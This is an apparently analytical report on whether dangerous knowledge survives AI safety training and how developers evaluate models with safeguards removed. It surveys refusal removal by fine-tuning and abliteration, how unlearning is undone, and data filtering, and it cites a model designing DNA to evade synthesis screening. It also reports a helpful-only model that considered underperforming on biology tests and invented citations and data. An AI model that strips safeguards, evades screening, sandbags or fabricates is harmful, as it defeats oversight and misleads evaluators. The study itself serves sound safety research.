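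Bowen and colleagues had done a smaller version of the experiment in an appendix to their paper on safety reporting. They fine-tuned five Llama-3 models to comply and tested them on WMDP's chemistry questions. The 8B model's refusal rate on dangerous open-ended questions fell from 80% to 8%, while its multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 0.54 to 0.52. The Llama-3.1 70B model's refusal rate fell from 46% to 8%, and its accuracy stayed at 0.64.

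The 1B model scored 0.22 before removal and 0.23 after, both close to chance, so it had no measurable knowledge to preserve. Dombrowski and colleagues later scored the same model at 0.40 on chemistry, probably because they extracted the answers differently. Comparisons of scores before and after removal are more reliable than the absolute scores.

In the appendix, Bowen and colleagues also scored the accuracy of the answers to the open-ended questions. Once refusals were gone, accuracy rose from 0.15 to 0.23 in the Llama-3.3 70B model, stayed at 0.15 in the other 70B model, and fell in the three smaller ones. If refusals had been holding back knowledge, accuracy should have risen sharply.

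Bowen and colleagues rightly distrust these figures. There were only 39 questions, and the judge credited some models with more correct answers than their refusal rates made possible. The result is too weak to show that knowledge was missing. But it means the evidence for surviving knowledge comes mainly from multiple-choice tests, where a model only has to recognise the right answer, which is easier than writing a correct and usable explanation.

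### What safe completion changes

OpenAI's move from refusal training to safe completion changes what a model is willing to write. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes a reward, used during reinforcement learning, that multiplies each answer's safety score by its helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe answer therefore gets no reward, however helpful it is, while a borderline answer loses only part of its reward. The model can still score well for helpfulness by explaining why it can't go further and suggesting a safe alternative.

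OpenAI's reason for the change is evidence that refusal training can leave knowledge in place. Its older model o3, which had refusal training, fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material but refused when the same question sounded malicious. The model had the information in both cases, and refusal training had taught it to respond to the apparent intent of the request.

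To isolate the effect of safe completion, OpenAI trained two models with a recipe similar to the one for o4-mini, its small reasoning model. The two had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, and differed only in whether that training taught refusal or safe completion. The safety gain on dual-use prompts described earlier comes from comparing these models on about 9,000 prompts. Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, where the average score for safe answers increased by more than one point on a four-point scale. Instead of flatly refusing, the safe-completion model gave warnings, safe alternatives and permitted information.

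The safe-completion model's remaining failures were also milder. Another model graded unsafe answers by how bad the harm could be and how likely it was, and the safe-completion model had fewer failures in the more serious grades. It was unsafe slightly more often than the refusal model in only one category, malicious prompts about illicit activity. OpenAI thinks the additional failures there were probably minor.

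Human reviewers broadly agreed. They compared the two models' answers to prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal model's answer more helpful 30% of the time. The share of answers they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model.

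On 620 prompts about biological risks, the two models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. OpenAI reports a larger difference between its released models, with 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers to these prompts carrying moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. But those two models differ in much more than safety training, so safe completion can't explain the whole difference.

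OpenAI measured the dangerous information in the models' answers but did not test how much the models retained. There is no reason to expect safe-completion training to erase knowledge, and a model can leave dangerous details out of an answer only if it can recognize them to some degree. With their safeguards removed, a safe-completion model and a model trained to refuse would presumably have about the same dangerous capability.

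### Unlearning

Unlearning methods are meant to remove a subject from a model that has already learned it. O'Brien and colleagues tested one called circuit breaking, which trains the model so that hazardous text no longer produces its usual internal activations, while harmless text still does. When nobody had tampered with the model, circuit breaking lowered scores on multiple-choice questions about biological threats more than any of the data filters the team tested, with little loss of general knowledge.

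Circuit breaking rapidly lost its effect when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The model can't have relearned the hazardous facts from these articles, so it must have kept all or most of them in a form that ordinary training could expose again.

Other unlearning methods have done no better. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, review earlier work and conclude that current methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) puts the figure at a few hundred steps, which take negligible computing power. Rathi and Radford say the methods fail because models don't store capabilities in a way that lets a developer cleanly remove one afterwards.

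### Leaving hazardous texts out of pretraining

A developer can instead keep hazardous text out of pretraining so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on the full dataset and the others on filtered versions. To filter the data, they searched every document for terms from a blocklist. The strict filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main dataset. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents from the last phase of pretraining and restored those classified as harmless.

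Because so many WMDP questions are guessable, the team dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models scored at about chance on it. They showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

The filtering also survived later training much better than unlearning did. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores on biological threats unchanged. The team then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the hazardous topics, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. But the whole attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. A well-funded group could afford far more, and the experiment doesn't show how long the filtering would hold up against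 a larger attack.

Rathi and Radford filtered training data more finely, removing individual words and passages. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show any real dangerous capability, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in for the hazardous subject and tried to keep the rest of biology. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents only reduced performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with one thirtieth of the computing power. The filtered models also resisted hostile fine-tuning ten times better than models treated with a leading unlearning method.

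*DETER* (2026) investigates whether developers can use the hazardous text during pretraining, instead of discarding it, to make the model harder to fine-tune on the subject later. O'Brien and colleagues tried mixing in documents with deliberately false biology, written by another model. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

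#### The cost to legitimate science

O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated ability, but they tested harmless biology only with high-school and college questions. They left out virology and medical genomics because these overlap too much with the hazardous material. That makes sense for checking whether the filter spared ordinary biology, but it means the test did not show whether the model became less useful to the people most likely to be affected, such as vaccine researchers.

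Rathi and Radford filtered out medical text, which makes the drawback of filtering easier to see. Their filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, so they would be useless to a doctor. The models showed no noticeable loss on multiple-choice questions about biology and other subjects. But as stricter filters made the models forget more medicine, the models also got worse at predicting biology papers. This trade-off was less severe when the researchers removed individual passages instead of whole documents.

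A developer might partly avoid this drawback by making two versions of a model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes a technique that concentrates dual-use knowledge in a small part of the model during training. The developer can remove that part before general release and keep the complete model for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement, in which a filtered model can look up dual-use texts in a database only when working for a trusted user.

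#### Where filtering falls short

The database would work because filtered models can still use hazardous information when it is given to them. O'Brien and colleagues gave the models biology questions with a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the passage, but no combination of defences worked when the team both fine-tuned a model and gave it the passage.

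O'Brien and colleagues argue that this may not help an attacker much, since someone who can search for a text can also read it. That argument is weaker when a model can find, read and combine hundreds of papers for its user.

Filtering has also had less success in models that work with genetic sequences. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left viral genomes out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning may restore the harmful capabilities. Even without fine-tuning, the researchers could use the model's internal activations to predict the effects of mutations and the virulence of viruses about as well as with a model trained without filtering.

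The study of protein models gives a more cautious assessment of Evo 2. It reports that fine-tuning on the excluded genomes improved some dual-use capabilities, but that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the data filtering. It is therefore hard to say how much the filtering achieved. It may also be easier to infer an unseen virus's properties from other genomes than an unseen laboratory fact from other text, in which case the results for language models and sequence models needn't conflict.

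### Teaching safe behaviour during pretraining

Unlike filtering, safety pretraining keeps most of the information in harmful text but changes how the model learns to respond to it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried this on models with 1.7 billion parameters. They had another model rewrite harmful web pages with context and warnings, and turn the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses. They also added educational texts explaining why harmful behaviour is wrong, and tags marking harmful passages.

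All the models then got ordinary safety training, after which they complied with almost no harmful requests. The differences appeared only after the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety. The table shows how often attacks succeeded after this fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
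| With harmful text rewritten | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 20.0% |
| With warning tags added | about 8% |

In the second row, a model trained only on the safest text became more compliant with harmful requests. This can be consistent with the results on filtering because Maini and colleagues measured whether models complied, while O'Brien and colleagues measured what they knew. A model trained on no text about a dangerous subject may agree to help with it but have nothing useful to offer.

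Filtering doesn't always make refusals harder to teach. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones. They removed a technical subject, whereas Maini and colleagues removed offensive and harmful material of every kind. That may explain the difference, but nobody has tested it directly.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* used the same kind of model and data to find the best time to introduce safety material. The researchers pretrained models on safe text and added the safety material at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest before any fine-tuning, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% gave the best results. When the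 developer used the warning tags to steer the model's output, including them from the beginning worked best.

Safety pretraining seemed to do little harm to these models' general ability. Their average benchmark scores were between 35.6% and 37.2%, and the model that began safety pretraining earliest scored highest. But models this small do poorly on many of the tasks anyway. Each solved fewer than 8% of the school mathematics problems, so the benchmarks could hardly have detected a loss of advanced scientific skill.

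### Is refusal shallow?

Researchers often call refusal "shallow". The term comes partly from a 2024 study by Qi and colleagues, which Maini and colleagues cite for the finding that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. People also use "shallow" to mean that refusal is easy to remove, or that the model still has the dangerous knowledge.

The Safety Gap results support both broader meanings for the models that FAR.AI tested. Abliteration, which removes a single direction from the activations, raised the 8B Llama's compliance with bioweapon requests from 0% to 98% but barely changed its accuracy or text quality. It would probably have done more damage if refusal had been closely tied to the model's knowledge. The method failed on the smallest Qwen model, where the team couldn't find a suitable direction to remove.

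Maini and colleagues' results suggest that refusals are more durable when a model learns them during pretraining. But they tested this with harmless fine-tuning of the kind an ordinary business might do, so the results don't show that the refusals can survive someone deliberately training the model to comply. The study of timing did include deliberate attacks, using jailbreaks optimised against each model. With ordinary text generation, the point at which safety pretraining began made no noticeable difference to how well these jailbreaks worked.

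#### Do the results apply to the largest models?

The finding that knowledge survives safety training probably generalizes across models. It held at every size from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters in the Llama family. OpenAI saw a similar result with gpt-oss, which kept its benchmark scores when it stopped refusing. There is also evidence from 2024's closed models. Bowen and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's o1 could answer 70–75% of WMDP's chemistry questions, although it complied with only 10–15% of dangerous chemistry requests.

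It is less certain how easily refusals can be removed from the newest models. Dombrowski and colleagues note that the Llama and Qwen models had fairly simple safety training, and that models designed to resist tampering might have a smaller gap, although earlier defences of that kind proved brittle. Abliteration requires editing a model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model unless someone steals the weights.

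The filtering results are the hardest to extend to leading models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues used larger models but stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP's biology questions. A leading model is trained on far more text, so more hazardous material could get through the filter. It could also work out missing facts from related science or find them with a search tool.

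By August 2025, several leading developers had said that they filter harmful content from their pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much they had removed, or how they had checked that the filtering worked.

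## How do developers test what a model can do without its safeguards?

If dangerous knowledge is still in a model's weights, developers need to know how much someone could do with it. The easiest way to find out is to ask the model questions, but the most realistic way is to give two groups of people the same difficult task, let only one group use the model, and compare how well they do.

### Which version developers test

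Developers need a helpful-only model only for tasks that the safety-trained model might refuse. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 in June 2026, it used an earlier helpful-only version for automated tests on known biological weapons, expert red-teaming and uplift trials. It used the final model for tests of biological sequence design and an exercise on protecting crops, because refusals were unlikely to lower those results.

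In the July card for Opus 5, results come from the final snapshot with safeguards unless Anthropic specifies otherwise. Most of the dangerous-capability tests are exceptions.

| Evaluation | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests on known biological weapons | Earlier helpful-only version | Several snapshots and a helpful-only version, best score reported |
| Automated tests of biological design | Final model | Several snapshots and a helpful-only version, best score reported |
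| Expert red-teaming and uplift trials | Earlier helpful-only version | Not run |
| Crop-protection exercise | Final model | Not run |
| Influence campaign | Helpful-only version | Helpful-only version scored, trained version refused |
| Cyber capability | Mythos 5 without safeguards | Production safeguards off |

Opus 5 presumably kept its safety training in the cyber tests, so "production safeguards off" does not mean helpful-only. The general rule also holds only loosely for tests outside this table. Anthropic tested how Opus 5 handles harmful requests without the real-time monitoring it has in production, so "with safeguards" can mean only the trained refusals and perhaps a system prompt.

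Reporting the best score from several versions makes sense for estimating the most a model can do. But Anthropic doesn't say which version of Opus 5 got which score, so readers can't tell whether refusals lowered the ordinary snapshots' scores or the helpful-only version had lost some skill. The highest of several noisy scores also tends to be a little too high, though overestimating a model's ability is safer than underestimating it.

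For Mythos 5, Anthropic did not compare the helpful-only version's performance with the final model's, but expected the two to be broadly similar. It also noticed that the helpful-only version considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks, but concluded that this made no significant difference.

### Knowledge and troubleshooting questions

Opus 5 scored 0.59 on questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, which is mostly about practical laboratory problems, such as working out why an experiment failed. This makes it harder than a test of textbook facts, and experts averaged only 0.221. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.45, Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56.

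Anthropic counts a score as notable if it reaches the expert average. Every one of these models scores at least twice that average, so the comparison with experts no longer helps to decide which of them is dangerous. The ranking doesn't help much either, because Opus 5 scores higher than Mythos 5 here, although Anthropic considers Mythos 5 more capable in biology.

Question sets are most useful when a model does badly. A model that can't answer questions about virology, and isn't refusing or deliberately underperforming, is unlikely to guide anyone through a virology project. A good score is much weaker evidence of danger because each question defines the problem to be solved. Someone working on a real project has to notice that there is a problem, and may have to solve many others first.

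### Long written tasks

Anthropic also uses two long virology tasks, in which the model designs a complete process for acquiring a pathogen. Graders mark the result against a rubric, and Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872.

These tasks test whether a model can keep a plan consistent over many steps, which separate questions can't do. But the scores also depend on how the model writes. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on the first task, below the older Opus 4.7 (0.82) and Mythos Preview (0.81). Anthropic looked at the answers and found that Mythos 5 tended to write less and skip small steps that the rubric rewards, but didn't think the model was less capable. Differences this small can come from writing style, so Opus 5 passing the 0.80 mark by 0.002 probably doesn't mean much.

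In a third test, the model designs DNA fragments that could get past the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. Opus 5 produced workable designs that passed at least one screening method for 7 of 10 pathogens, while Mythos 5 did so for 2. Anthropic isn't confident that this difference would carry over to a real attempt, partly because of how the grading works.

All three tests are limited because nobody makes what the model designs. Anthropic says it could not check experimentally whether the biological designs from its Mythos 5 evaluations would work. A grader can judge whether a plan looks right, but biological work often fails for reasons that aren't visible in the plan.

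### Agentic tasks

In an agentic test, the model gets a goal, some tools and a limited amount of time, and works without further help. These tests suit cybersecurity particularly well because a program can check the result. For example, if the task is to read a secret file on another machine, the program checks whether the model returned the secret.

ExploitBench, for example, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model must turn each vulnerability into a working exploit, and gets credit for up to 16 intermediate achievements. The test reruns the model's solution with different memory layouts, so that an exploit with a hard-coded address fails.

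Anthropic compared Opus 5 with the older Opus 4.8 and the stronger Mythos 5 on this and several similar tests:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with at least some success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, complete exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
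| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

In OSS-Fuzz, the model tries to find an unknown flaw in open-source software and exploit it. Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5, but turned far fewer of them into complete exploits. If Anthropic had only counted the targets where a model had some success, the two would have looked about equally capable. The partial scores show where Opus 5 fails, which helps developers decide what to block.

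CyScenarioBench is closer to a real attack because it simulates whole operations, with several dependent stages, defensive monitoring and employees. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, went further by giving early versions of Opus 5 entire simulated networks to attack. Opus 5 completed the attack on a network called "The Last Ones" in 8 of 10 attempts. On a better-protected network, "Doing Life", its best attempt reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, although its average was lower than Mythos 5's.

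The Institute concluded that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it is already inside. It noted that its test networks were easier to attack than real ones because they were small, nobody responded when the system detected an intrusion, and the model started with access and a target. But the Institute thinks the model would probably have done better with a larger computing budget.

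Biology has fewer tasks that a program can mark. One of them uses unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. The model gets RNA sequences with measurements but isn't told what the measurements mean. It then predicts the values for other sequences and designs new ones that should score highly. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people highly skilled in machine learning and biology, who had up to three hours, compared with two for the models.

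Opus 5's average score was above the 75th percentile of those people on both prediction and design. This is good evidence of skill because the data were unpublished, so the model couldn't have memorized them. Anthropic considers a good result necessary but not sufficient to show that a model can design new biological sequences. Sequence design is only an early step towards a weapon, and the test doesn't involve growing, testing or releasing anything.

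### The influence-campaign evaluation

Anthropic's influence-campaign evaluation is the clearest example of testing a model with and without its safeguards. The fully trained Opus 5 refused, and the helpful-only version fell well short of working alone, though Anthropic's verdict on that version is less straightforward than it sounds.

Anthropic tells the model to run a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media platforms. In one scenario, it has to discourage people from voting for a particular candidate, and in the other, find and inflame divisions between groups in a country. The model can create accounts, post, read replies and track how its posts perform. The platforms ban accounts and limit how fast it can act, and the simulated operator may change the objective halfway through.

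For Opus 5, Anthropic made the evaluation harder. A model now has to find phone numbers and email addresses before it can open accounts. The evaluation has three difficulty levels, which differ in the number of fake personas, the number of platforms and the length of the campaign. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each level, scored the campaigns with a 32-point rubric and published the median score at the highest level.

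| Helpful-only version of | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Opus 5 got 73% of the points in one scenario and 81% in the other. These scores seem high for a model that is nowhere near running a campaign, but Anthropic thinks Opus 5 would need substantial human direction for many steps of a real one. Anthropic may well be right, since a campaign can earn most of the points and still fail because of the few things it got wrong. But Anthropic doesn't publish the score that would count as running a campaign alone, so nobody else can check its conclusion against the scores.

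Five weeks later, in September 2026, the same kind of evaluation produced a different result. Anthropic reported that helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored within the range it associates with Tier 2, one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. It called the result inconclusive because models now seem to score too close to the maximum for the test to be informative, and because the people being manipulated are simulated. Both reservations seem fair, but the second applied equally in July, when Anthropic used the test to support a reassuring conclusion.

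The trained version's refusals are evidence that Opus 5 would turn down an ordinary user who asked directly for such a campaign. But both scenarios obviously violate Anthropic's rules, so the refusals don't show what would happen if someone split the same work into smaller requests that look more innocent.

### Expert red-teaming

Automated tests can only find what their designers thought to measure, so developers also use expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get the most dangerous help they can from the model and rate what they receive.

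Anthropic's own specialists and outside ones, including a team from the consultancy Deloitte, tested a helpful-only version of Mythos 5 that could search the web and use research tools. Two biologists rated it as equal to or better than a knowledgeable specialist. Chemists rated its help at or near specialist level in a few areas, including choosing between candidate substances and planning purchases.

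The red-teamers also found weaknesses that test scores would not have revealed. The model invented citations and data, made arithmetic errors, and preferred complicated designs to simple ones that were more likely to work. Its initial plans were so optimistic that reviewers repeatedly made it retract them. It sounded equally confident about numbers it had looked up and numbers it had made up. When the outside team embedded scientific mistakes in some of its requests, the model often noticed them but carried out the requests anyway.

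These observations are valuable, but they don't measure uplift, because the experts already know a lot about the subject and there is no comparison group working without the model. The experts also judged for themselves whether the scenarios they had developed with the model were feasible. Most importantly, an expert can spot a number the model has invented. Anthropic found in its chemistry tests that people with more expertise got more out of the model, so the red-teamers' experience is weak evidence of what a beginner could do.

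### Trials with human participants

An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. In Anthropic's 2025 trial on planning to acquire biological weapons, for example, one group could use only the internet, and another also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Each group had 8 to 10 participants, who had up to two days to write a plan. Experts then graded the plans.

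Removing the safeguards matters because, if the model had refused, the two groups would have had roughly the same resources. The trial would then have measured the effect of the refusals rather than how much the model could help.

Developers usually summarize the result as an uplift ratio, the average score of the group with the model divided by the average score of the group without it. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. In the 2025 trial, participants with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% and the internet group averaged 25%, a ratio of about 2.5.

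#### What a small trial can tell you

Suppose nine people in a trial use only the internet and score an average of 30 points out of 100. Nine others also have access to a model and average 60. The uplift ratio is 60 ÷ 30 = 2.

People differ a lot, so another eighteen participants would have produced a different ratio. Say the standard deviation is 15 points in the internet group and 18 in the model group. Dividing each by the square root of nine gives a standard error of 5 points for the first average and 6 for the second. As fractions of the averages, these are 5/30 ≈ 0.17 and 6/60 = 0.10. The uncertainty of the ratio comes from combining the two:

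√(0.17² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.19

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times this amount on either side on a logarithmic scale, which gives a range from roughly 1.4 to 2.9. A more exact method for such small groups would make the range slightly wider. The trial shows that the model helped, but the range is too wide to tell whether it made plans 40% better or nearly three times as good, and a developer might want quite different safeguards in those two cases.

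The ratio also depends heavily on the internet group's score. If the two averages had been 15 and 45, the model would have added the same 30 points, but the ratio would be 3. An easy task tends to produce a small ratio because the internet group already does well, while a very hard task can produce a very large ratio even if the model adds only a couple of points.

The ratio compares scores on a plan, so twice the score doesn't mean twice the chance of making a weapon, particularly if every plan contains a mistake that would stop it from working.

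#### The 2026 trials

The trials for Mythos 5 were even smaller. In the chemical trial, seven chemists with PhDs had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports that the chemists with the model did significantly better, but one unusually good or bad participant can greatly change the result of a comparison group of three.

In the biological trial, each of the five teams had a biologist, someone with operational experience and someone skilled at using language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but reviewers tested their plans and found critical gaps in all of them. Anthropic doesn't describe a comparison group without the model, so the exercise is closer to red-teaming than to a controlled trial.

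Anthropic's strongest result came from the crop-protection exercise. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with a language-model expert for 16 hours to develop a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

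Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. It might have, but there were only six teams. If the type of biologist made no difference, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. Even if specialists normally do better, so small a sample wouldn't reliably show it. Every team had the model, so the figure for time saved depends on the graders' estimate of how long people would have needed without it.

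#### A trial in a real laboratory

All of these exercises end with a document. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues instead had 153 novices do laboratory tasks that together modelled the steps of producing a virus from genetic material. Some participants could use mid-2025 language models, and the others had only the internet.

On the main measure, completing the whole series of tasks, 4 of the 77 participants with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). A standard calculation from these counts gives an uplift ratio of 0.8, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 2.8. The trial therefore can't rule out that the models more than doubled the success rate, or that they cut it by more than half.

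The results for individual tasks are more informative because more people completed them than completed the whole procedure. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but nearly all the novices failed the whole procedure with or without a model.

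The abstract does not specify whether the models' safeguards were active. If they were, refusals could explain some of the missing uplift, and the trial would describe what ordinary users could get in 2025. If they were off, the trial would be evidence about the models' underlying capability.

The trial tested models that are now more than a year old. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are much more capable, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable laboratory trial of any 2026 model. The result is still a good reason not to infer practical danger from a high score on virology questions, because models that were already good at such questions had at most a modest effect on laboratory work.

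### From results to a threshold decision

Developers compare these results with a written description of a dangerous level of capability and decide whether the model fits it, rather than combining the results with a formula. Two of Anthropic's descriptions concern chemical and biological weapons.

A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. A model has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the rare expertise that currently limits the development of new weapons. The test is whether a well-resourced team could use the model for work, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

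Anthropic finds it hard to say whether its models meet the CB-1 description, so it treats Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 as if they do and applies the corresponding safeguards. This makes the precise test scores less important. If Opus 5 had scored 0.79 instead of 0.802 on the long virology task, Anthropic would almost certainly have made the same decision.

#### The CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5

The CB-2 threshold was much harder to judge. Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that Mythos 5 did not cross it, but said this was far less clear than for earlier models. It also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and that the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

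The main evidence that Mythos 5 crossed the threshold was the crop-protection exercise, the red-teamers' high opinion of the model, and a test in which it predicted whether modified virus shells would assemble correctly. In that test, Anthropic gave models training data that could easily mislead them. Earlier models' predictions got worse when they used it, but Mythos 5's did not. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of better scientific judgement.

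However, Anthropic cited two weaknesses. Mythos 5 was good at recombining published ideas but rarely produced new ones. It also showed poor strategic judgement, because it tended to accept the user's assumptions and carry out plans even after identifying flaws in them.

The second weakness may come partly from the version that Anthropic tested. The red-teamers used a helpful-only model, and training a model never to refuse can also make it less willing to contradict people, as the MATS and Anthropic Fellows researchers found with users' delusions. The final Mythos 5 might object more often to a bad plan. If so, someone who got past its external filters without changing the model's usual behavior could get better scientific advice than the red-teamers did. Anthropic could check this by giving both versions harmless research plans with deliberate mistakes.

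Anthropic gave two more general reasons for caution about the high scores. AI models tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and getting the best scientific results from them takes expertise in both the science and the models. The first reason is convincing, and Hong and colleagues' results support it. The second is weaker for CB-2 than for CB-1, since a well-resourced team could hire both kinds of expert.

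The result also depended on how the threshold was worded. Before version 3.3, Anthropic's policy described this threat as models that significantly help threat actors, without requiring that they replace scarce experts. Anthropic's own statement about Mythos 5 seems to imply that the model would have crossed the threshold under that wording. One argument for the narrower definition is that almost any good research tool helps a weapons programme a little. But the change made the threshold harder to cross, so "did not cross CB-2" doesn't mean the same thing for Anthropic models assessed before and after it.

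The decision made less difference than it might have. Anthropic released the model to the public as Fable 5, with new filters that block advanced biology, and kept Mythos 5 for vetted users. Anthropic still thought a determined, well-resourced state might have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected capabilities, for example by stealing the weights.

The later decisions relied heavily on this one. In July, Anthropic placed Opus 5 below CB-2 because it judged the model less capable than Mythos 5, based largely on the protein-design projects that Opus 5 failed to finish. In September, it again placed its newest model, Mythos 5.1, below the threshold, "with some uncertainty".

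#### OpenAI's "Critical" rating of Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra had done well enough in preliminary tests that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so.

A model can qualify as Critical by exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI published evidence mainly about unknown flaws.

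Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of those vulnerabilities in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less text. During the test, it also discovered two flaws that it could not have memorized, because nobody had reported them, and used them in an exploit.

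Specialists then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it started with an ordinary account and gained full control.

This is stronger evidence than anything available for CB-2, because testers can check directly whether an exploit works. It still falls short of the threshold, which refers to "many" critical systems and to work without human intervention. OpenAI describes one browser and one operating system, and does not say how much the specialists helped. Treating the model as Critical was still sensible, because a model that can break into both would probably succeed against other software.

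Astra's published benchmark results come from Daybreak Blue, the access level that OpenAI offers to selected cyber defenders. That version has fewer restrictions than the public one, but OpenAI doesn't call it helpful-only. This hardly matters for a model that crosses a threshold, because removing more safeguards wouldn't make it less capable. It would matter a great deal if Astra had fallen just short, because refusals might have kept it below the threshold.

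The rating also changed how OpenAI handled the model before release. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra, monitored every internal use in which the model had access to tools, and paused work that did not comply with the new rules. A threshold decision therefore affects who can use the unprotected model inside the company as well as what the company releases.

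## How should refusals count in a capability score?

A safety-trained model may refuse to answer questions on a capability test. If the tester marks refusals as wrong, the score drops when the model refuses more often, even if its knowledge hasn't changed. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-6 Astra refused so many questions that its score was either 63% or 90%, depending on how OpenAI counted the refusals.

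### Three scoring rules

Suppose a model takes a 200-question test. It gets 120 questions right and 30 wrong, and refuses 50. Its successor gets 100 right and 20 wrong, and refuses 80. The tester can count the refusals as wrong answers, leave them out, or count them as right answers.

| Score | Formula | First model | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | R/(R+W+F) | 120/200 = 60% | 100/200 = 50% |
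| Answered-only | R/(R+W) | 120/150 = 80% | 100/120 ≈ 83% |
| Upper bound | (R+F)/(R+W+F) | 170/200 = 85% | 180/200 = 90% |

The successor may have exactly the same knowledge as the first model but refuse 30 more questions, 20 of which the first model got right and 10 of which it got wrong. Those refusals would lower the raw score and raise the upper bound, so neither change on its own shows that the successor knows less or more.

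The gap between the raw score and the upper bound is the share of questions the model refused, which is 25 points for the first model and 40 for the successor. If the tester has identified every refusal, the model would have scored between those two values had it answered everything. A model that refused every question would have a raw score of 0%, an upper bound of 100%, and no answered-only score.

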